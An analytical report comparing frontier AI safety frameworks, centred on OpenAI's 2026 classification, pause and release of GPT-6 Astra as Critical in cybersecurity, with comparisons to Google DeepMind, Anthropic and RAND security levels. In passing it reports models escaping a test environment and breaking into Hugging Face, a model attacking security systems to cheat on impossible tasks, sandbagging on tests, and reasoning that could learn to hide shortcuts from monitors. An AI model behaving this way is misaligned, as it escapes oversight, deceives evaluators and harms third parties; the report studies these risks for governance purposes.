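Two passages in the 2025 framework applied to a model in this position. One requires extra safeguards during development for any model that has reached Critical or that OpenAI expects to reach it. The other requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards fit for a Critical model.

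OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls, such as isolated test environments and stronger protection for the weights. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training.

This satisfied the halt clause only if the new controls were the missing standards, and OpenAI did not say that they were. It could argue that the clause had not yet taken effect, because it had not found Astra to be Critical. But in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company described treating models as past a threshold when it could not rule that out. Under that practice, the clause applied on 7 August, and a strict reader would have expected a complete stop until the standards existed.

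OpenAI went further in some ways than the framework required. It committed to having government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model, and a White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay.

### 18 August: paused work and a planned revision

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, and a significant number of Astra workloads remained paused until they met the new security standard. Safety and alignment work was to move to the more secure systems first.

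The Critical finding explains the strictest controls on Astra, but the general two-week pause would probably have happened without it. In July, OpenAI models other than Astra had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An OpenAI spokesperson later told Fortune (2026) that "everything was paused after Hugging Face", and that the company then took extra time to make sure the launch was safe.

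OpenAI also extended its monitoring to training and tests that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Automated systems check for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. If they report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. For High models, the framework requires protection against misalignment only in large-scale internal use, so at least part of this monitoring was voluntary.

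The post ended with a plan to "evolve" the framework. In April 2025 OpenAI had written that it expected to update it before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra reached that level before the update.

### 1 and 3 September: confirmation and release

OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, after putting the new requirements in place. Four days later, it confirmed that Astra was Critical and announced in the same post that its safeguards were sufficient for release. At that point, the framework required adequate safeguards during development and before release, but it didn't require a minimum delay. The public release came 27 days after the first warning.

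The evidence for the level combined test scores and judgment. Astra got full marks on one public test of hacking ability. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the material in training, so it built a newer version of the test, and Astra still did far better than its predecessor. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, but the expert assessments that OpenAI described covered a browser and an operating system, so somebody had to judge that the ability would carry over to others. The same results would have made a weaker case for Critical under the 2023 wording, which required the ability to extend to all software projects. They would fit the old definition of High quite well, since it already included valuable attacks on hardened targets without human help.

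On 1 September, OpenAI said that safeguards for a Critical model must address both people misusing the model and the model itself taking unauthorised actions. This was the closest the company came during the episode to publishing the standards in the halt clause, but it described aims and test results without saying what results would be good enough.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the standard version refuses more advanced cybersecurity tasks, including writing code that demonstrates an attack. A small group of testers got the fuller abilities first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme. The framework lists trust-based access as one of several ways to protect against malicious users, but doesn't require restricted access at Critical. OpenAI chose it here, along with refusals and monitoring.

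The test results show why one layer would not have been enough. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests, a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 59 per cent, but a patient attacker can keep trying.

OpenAI also gave the models very hard or impossible tasks on which they could try to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual protections, tried this in 56 per cent of one set of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI released the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a technical report, alongside the model. Six days later, according to the card's change log, OpenAI clarified that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and that readers should weigh it together with signs that the model can recognise tests and with the limits of monitoring.

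The system card also reports that Astra scored below the preliminary marks on all four current tests for Critical ability in biology. Its closest result was 0.53 against a mark of 0.60. OpenAI said several of these marks were difficult to set and expects to change them, so a future model could be rated Critical in biology partly because the marks changed.

### Later versions of Astra

The framework's main text has no rule that carries a Critical classification over to later versions of a model. OpenAI has to assess a new or updated release if it could plausibly reach a threshold and an existing safeguards report doesn't already deal with the risks. OpenAI might therefore release an improved Astra under the original safeguards report if that report still covered the risks. A later version number doesn't show that OpenAI has made a new finding about whether the model is Critical.

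Inside the company, OpenAI applies its protections to the whole family of "Astra models". The run it restarted in August was for future versions, so those versions were under the Critical regime before anyone could have tested the finished models.

The label is also hard to trace through products. On 29 September OpenAI added a section to the system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. Someone using a dot is using a model that OpenAI classed as Critical, but the product's name doesn't show this. By November OpenAI's *Safety* page also listed GPT-6 Cyber, whose name includes the field of the Critical finding but not the level.

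### How the press explained "Critical"

Reporters had to explain an unfamiliar term within hours, and some of the first accounts were careful. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) kept the phrase "cannot rule out" and described a pause in activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

Other coverage was less cautious about whether Astra had reached the Critical threshold. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* opened by reporting that OpenAI had assessed Astra's abilities as "critical", and gave the more cautious wording further down. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, wrote on 18 August that Astra had met the threshold. OpenAI's own post that day said only that it "may" have, and the company confirmed it two weeks later.

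An AI-generated summary also overstated the pause. *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026), on the incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, stated that OpenAI had "paused development" of the model. Anyone who relied on it would have thought that all work on Astra had stopped.

Several accounts described the ability as a danger. Forlini called it a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* called it a "threat level", which sounds like the old terrorism alert. The Android Central article also said OpenAI was going ahead with the release "despite these unprecedented security risks". eWeek distinguished ability from danger, pointing out that Astra's abilities did not mean every user could ask it to attack hardened systems.

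The journalists who wrote "risk" were using the word as OpenAI had in 2023. Even then the scheme was easy to get wrong. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) correctly explained that the company would score risks before and after mitigation and could release models at medium or below. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, set the limit one level too low, saying that a medium score after mitigation would block a release. It also said that a high score before mitigation would block a release, although the second score was meant to allow the release of such models once they were safe enough.

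Much of the thinking in OpenAI's framework dated from 2023, but the rules that governed Astra's release did not. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) and Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) both reported that most of the framework dated from 2023. A reader who then looked up the 2023 text would have wrongly concluded that Astra needed a score of medium before anyone outside OpenAI could use it.

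Forlini was closer to the text when she wrote that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at Critical so that it could work out further safeguards. This is a fair paraphrase of the halt clause, and it describes a stricter commitment than OpenAI's partial pause would suggest.

### Was the pause a success?

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the pause a positive sign. Axios reported her view that pacing AI development means companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, and that there is no single correct length of delay. By that measure, a short pause is long enough if the company met those standards.

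Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, also thought the effort was genuine, partly because more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without it. But he doubted that outsiders could count on it to last. He told Axios that how long such efforts continue depends on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment inside a company.

Forlini said it was difficult to tell whether the new protocols were adequate because OpenAI had not yet published a full technical account of the Hugging Face hack. The release is also difficult to assess, because OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests, designed the safeguards and decided that they were sufficient. The security firm Irregular also tested the model's hacking abilities.

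The framework seems to have affected what OpenAI did in August, and a company with no written threshold could have kept the tests private. There is weaker evidence that the framework would stop a release. Within weeks, OpenAI judged that its safeguards were ready, so it never had to choose between breaking the rule and accepting a long delay.

### No new framework yet

As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version of the Preparedness Framework, but it has published pieces of what one might contain. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a "safety case", an argument from evidence of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI was still "working on a framework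 to codify these practices".

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, covers the stages of a model's life. During research, the emphasis is on containing models in isolated environments. It shifts to testing alignment and monitoring behaviour during internal use, and to preventing misuse and misalignment at scale after release.

If OpenAI used a rule based on safety cases, every frontier training run would need a written safety argument, even for models that only reach High. Much less than now would depend on deciding exactly when a model becomes Critical. The rule would bring OpenAI's approach closer to Anthropic's Risk Reports, and would have the same drawback for anyone comparing companies.

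In the meantime, the 2025 text applies, including the instruction to halt development until OpenAI has specified standards for Critical models. OpenAI has described many of the controls it uses for Astra, but it has not yet written them into the framework as the standard for future Critical models.

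## Google DeepMind's capability levels and comparisons between companies

Google DeepMind uses the word "critical" for all its main thresholds, so a Gemini model at a "Critical Capability Level" may be much less capable than a model that OpenAI calls Critical. A Critical Capability Level (CCL) is an ability that could create a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. To set a CCL, the company identifies the main ways a model could lead to such harm, then works out the minimum abilities the model would need. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, has five CCLs, including ones for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and for machine learning research and development (ML R&D).

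| CCL | What the model can do | Recommended security level |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift level 1 | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyber uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact cyber attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation level 1 | Change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
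| ML R&D acceleration level 1 | It has already been used to speed up AI progress well beyond historical rates | 3 |
| ML R&D automation level 1 | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | 4 |

Every name ends in "level 1", although none of the five has a level 2. Google also doesn't assign a level to a model as a whole. It assesses each threshold separately, so a model could pass the cyber threshold while remaining far from the biological one. This avoids the difficulty Anthropic had when it tried to group unrelated abilities into one numbered level.

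Google also sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each CCL, to warn that a model might reach the CCL before the next full assessment. A model that reaches the alert threshold triggers a response plan, which usually means more safeguards. But if Google concludes that the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable, the plan may be to move the alert threshold.

The domains in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* have changed since the first version, which covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research in May 2024. Google DeepMind (2025) added the recommended security levels in February 2025, and the company added harmful manipulation as a domain that September.

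### Tracked Capability Levels

Version 3.1 introduced two Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) for harm that is "significant" but not "severe". The first covers the same kind of help with CBRN weapons as the CCL, but for attacks that would do less damage. The second covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to discover and use facts about its own situation. A model reaches this level if Google "cannot rule out" that, without further safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control.

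When a model reaches a CCL or a TCL, Google has to assess the residual risk before releasing the model to the public. For a CCL, it must also write a safety case. Only the CCLs come with recommended security levels and alert thresholds.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of GovAI's staff, supports the lower levels because earlier versions tied most requirements to severe harm. A model that could help someone kill a few dozen people might not have triggered those requirements before but might now. The post also points out that the two CBRN levels differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", which Google doesn't explain. OpenAI does give a figure for severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths.

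The TCL therefore moves some of the uncertainty to a lower threshold. Google considers the risk from a model that reaches neither a TCL nor a CCL acceptable for development and release. For CBRN, wrongly placing a model below both levels matters more than wrongly placing it between them, because a model between them still gets a residual risk assessment and a model below both doesn't need one. Cyber attacks and manipulation have no TCL, so a single threshold still decides those cases.

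### RAND's security levels

The security levels in Google's table come from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report on preventing theft of model weights. RAND defined five kinds of attack by the attacker's resources, then five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each meant to stop one kind of attack and all weaker ones.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Rough upper limit of the attack |
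|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for opportunities | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers on a standard operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable state hackers on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

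The steps between RAND's security levels are uneven, since the attacker's budget grows tenfold from SL1 to SL2 and a hundredfold from SL2 to SL3. RAND (2024) describes its attacker categories as thresholds "along a continuum of capabilities". The levels cover only theft, so a company could reach SL5 and still sell a model that answers dangerous questions.

Google's "Security Level 2+" extends SL2 with protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Possible measures include background checks, a team dedicated to insider threats, and staff who can respond to an intrusion at any hour. These improve on SL2, but RAND had already assigned insiders and crime syndicates to SL3. Google keeps SL3 as a separate, stronger level, with further measures such as preventing anyone from getting access alone. A reader who sees "2+" can tell that the protection is better than SL2 but not whether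 it would stop a crime syndicate. Laboratories that work at "BSL-2+" have a similar problem explaining what the plus sign includes.

Google gives a different reason for 2+ in each of the three misuse domains. For CBRN weapons, it argues that the people who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be able to steal it. For manipulation, it argues that harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. For hacking, Google accepts that states might want the model, but it expects automated defences to help and thinks that stronger security would probably slow innovation too much. The hacking level therefore reflects a judgment about how much protection is justified, rather than the abilities of the strongest likely thief.

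The levels are also recommendations to the whole industry. Google can accept weaker security for its own model if, for example, that security matches what other companies apply to similar models. It can also decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. In principle, Google could therefore let anyone download a model that exceeds a CCL, if it also judged the remaining risk of misuse acceptable.

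### The Gemini 4 assessment

Google's reports on individual models follow the framework's domains. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (Google DeepMind, November 2025) lists four of these domains and an exploratory approach to misalignment. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google DeepMind, October 2026) includes both CCL and TCL assessments for CBRN weapons and loss of control, but only CCL assessments for hacking and manipulation. Loss of control now includes automated AI research.

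On automated research, Google DeepMind found "no significant end-to-end acceleration", although AI was taking over some parts of the work. These two findings are more useful than a level, because "CCL not reached" would have left out the second, which is an early sign of what the threshold is meant to detect. The CBRN section also considers whether the model recognised that it was being tested or deliberately did badly, since either would make a low score less reassuring.

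A capability level also doesn't show whether the safeguards still work. At the stealth level, Google may monitor the model's written reasoning as a safeguard. If a company penalised a model in training for describing shortcuts in that reasoning, the model might learn to take the shortcuts without mentioning them. Monitoring would then be less reliable and the residual risk higher, but the model's capability level would stay the same.

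### Biological weapons under three policies

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all have a threshold for models that could help people with little expertise or money to make biological weapons. The wording below comes from version 3.1 of Google's framework, OpenAI's framework of April 2025, and version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, under which the company first applied ASL-3. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the Anthropic and OpenAI thresholds alongside those of other developers.

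| | Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Anthropic, CBRN-3 | OpenAI, High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help? | People with low to medium resources | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background |
| How much help? | Enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | "Significantly help" them make or obtain weapons and deploy them | "Meaningful" help that enables them to create known threats |
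| Compared with what? | A world without generative AI | Not stated in the definition | Tools available in 2021 |
| What follows? | Safety case before public release, security level 2+ recommended | ASL-3 safeguards against misuse and theft | Sufficient safeguards before release, suitable security during development |
| Who decides? | "The appropriate governance function" | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |

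The schemes already differ in the first row, because an actor can have money without scientific training, or the reverse. Google's threshold seems to cover an unemployed biology graduate more clearly than a wealthy cult with no scientists. Whether Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds cover a group depends on who in it knows any science.

The thresholds also cover different parts of the task. Suppose a model can guide a graduate through making a known pathogen but can't help spread it. The model meets the wording of OpenAI's threshold, which requires only that it help create the threat. It may not meet Anthropic's, which also includes deployment. Whether it meets Google's depends on how much expected harm it adds in certain "reference scenarios", which the framework doesn't describe.

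Expected harm measures something different from ability. Suppose an attack would kill 100,000 people, and a model raises a small group's chance of carrying it out from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. The group would still almost certainly fail, so it would be odd to say the model "enables" the attack. But the model adds 20 expected deaths per attempt, or 20,000 if a thousand groups try. Unless the reference scenarios fix the number of attempts, Google's threshold depends partly on how many people want to commit mass murder, which no test of the model can measure.

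Google and OpenAI both chose baselines that exclude today's AI. This is sensible because if testers compared each new model with the last one, every step could look small and no model would ever reach a threshold. But Google does consider other companies' models when it decides whether to release its own. If a rival's public model has the same ability and weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. OpenAI can also relax its safeguards because of a rival, but it has to announce the change, whereas Google treats the comparison as one ordinary factor in its assessment.

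The policies differ just as much in how clearly they name a decision-maker. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in 2025, it reported that its Safety Advisory Group had found both models below High in all three categories. Google's framework has a single paragraph on governance. In their post, the GovAI staff member complains that it doesn't identify who can block a release or explain what happens when teams disagree.

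"ASL-3", "High" and "CBRN uplift level 1" aren't equivalent grades. "ASL-3" refers to a set of safeguards, which a model can have without being past the capability threshold. "High" refers to an ability in any of three fields. "CBRN uplift level 1" refers to an ability in one field and doesn't include the security level, which is separate. A table that listed all three under "risk level" would therefore mix safeguards with estimates of ability.

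### The same words at other companies

Even companies that use the same words define them differently. Microsoft and OpenAI both have "high" and "critical" levels. In the wording METR quotes, Microsoft rates a model critical if it "significantly lowers the barriers" for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver a known CBRN weapon. OpenAI rates a model that gives novices similar help only High. The two companies could therefore grade the same model differently even if they agreed about what it can do.

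Meta uses "critical" for a level of risk, which applies when a model would uniquely enable one of the company's catastrophic scenarios. Meta promises to stop development if it can't reduce that risk. Amazon, like Google, calls its main thresholds critical. A headline about a "critical" model is therefore hard to interpret without the company's name and the field, and it is safest to check the definition too.

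### Attempts at a common scale

METR's comparison, the closest thing to a public scorecard, covers 12 companies and records which of nine elements each policy contains. For example, nine of the policies have capability thresholds, and eight have conditions for halting development. METR doesn't rank the companies or show how their levels correspond, and it warns that some policies differ substantially.

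The count of eight companies with conditions for halting development includes both Anthropic and OpenAI, although their conditions were never the same. The comparison also dates from December 2025, two months before Anthropic replaced its implied promise to pause with two much narrower ones. Anyone who used the list in late 2026 would have credited Anthropic with a commitment it had given up.

Other efforts have standardised the process but not the thresholds. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a model document for an imaginary developer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from an industry body that the large developers set up, describes emerging practice in testing for dangerous abilities. Shared testing methods would make results easier to compare, but companies with different thresholds could still give different labels to models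 with the same score.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closer to regulating the levels themselves. Companies that sign it must define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. This ensures that there is always another tier to prepare for, but it also means that every signatory can truthfully report that its model is below the highest tier. The code gives the schemes a common form, but companies write their own tiers, so the schemes don't share a scale. California's SB 53 is even looser. It requires large developers to describe their thresholds and allows, but doesn't require, several tiers.

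A single set of thresholds could be a mistake, because knowledge about these risks is changing quickly, and if every company copied the same wrong definition, none would have a better one. Regulators could instead ask each company to report how its model did against the other companies' published thresholds as well as its own. This would expose differences in wording without forcing any of them to abandon its scheme.

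RAND's levels are more widely used than any company's, probably because they describe attackers, and every company faces the same ones. Google uses them directly, and Anthropic has cited them to explain what it can't achieve alone. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the approach to research ideas, which a thief can learn in a short conversation. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* turns the top level into detailed requirements for data centres.

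Companies that use the same scale may not mean the same thing by it. Google adopts RAND's security goals but not its lists of concrete measures, which RAND didn't intend as a compliance standard. Companies also seldom disclose which level they have reached. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. The speaker said this was a personal estimate because the real levels were "not publicly stated anywhere".
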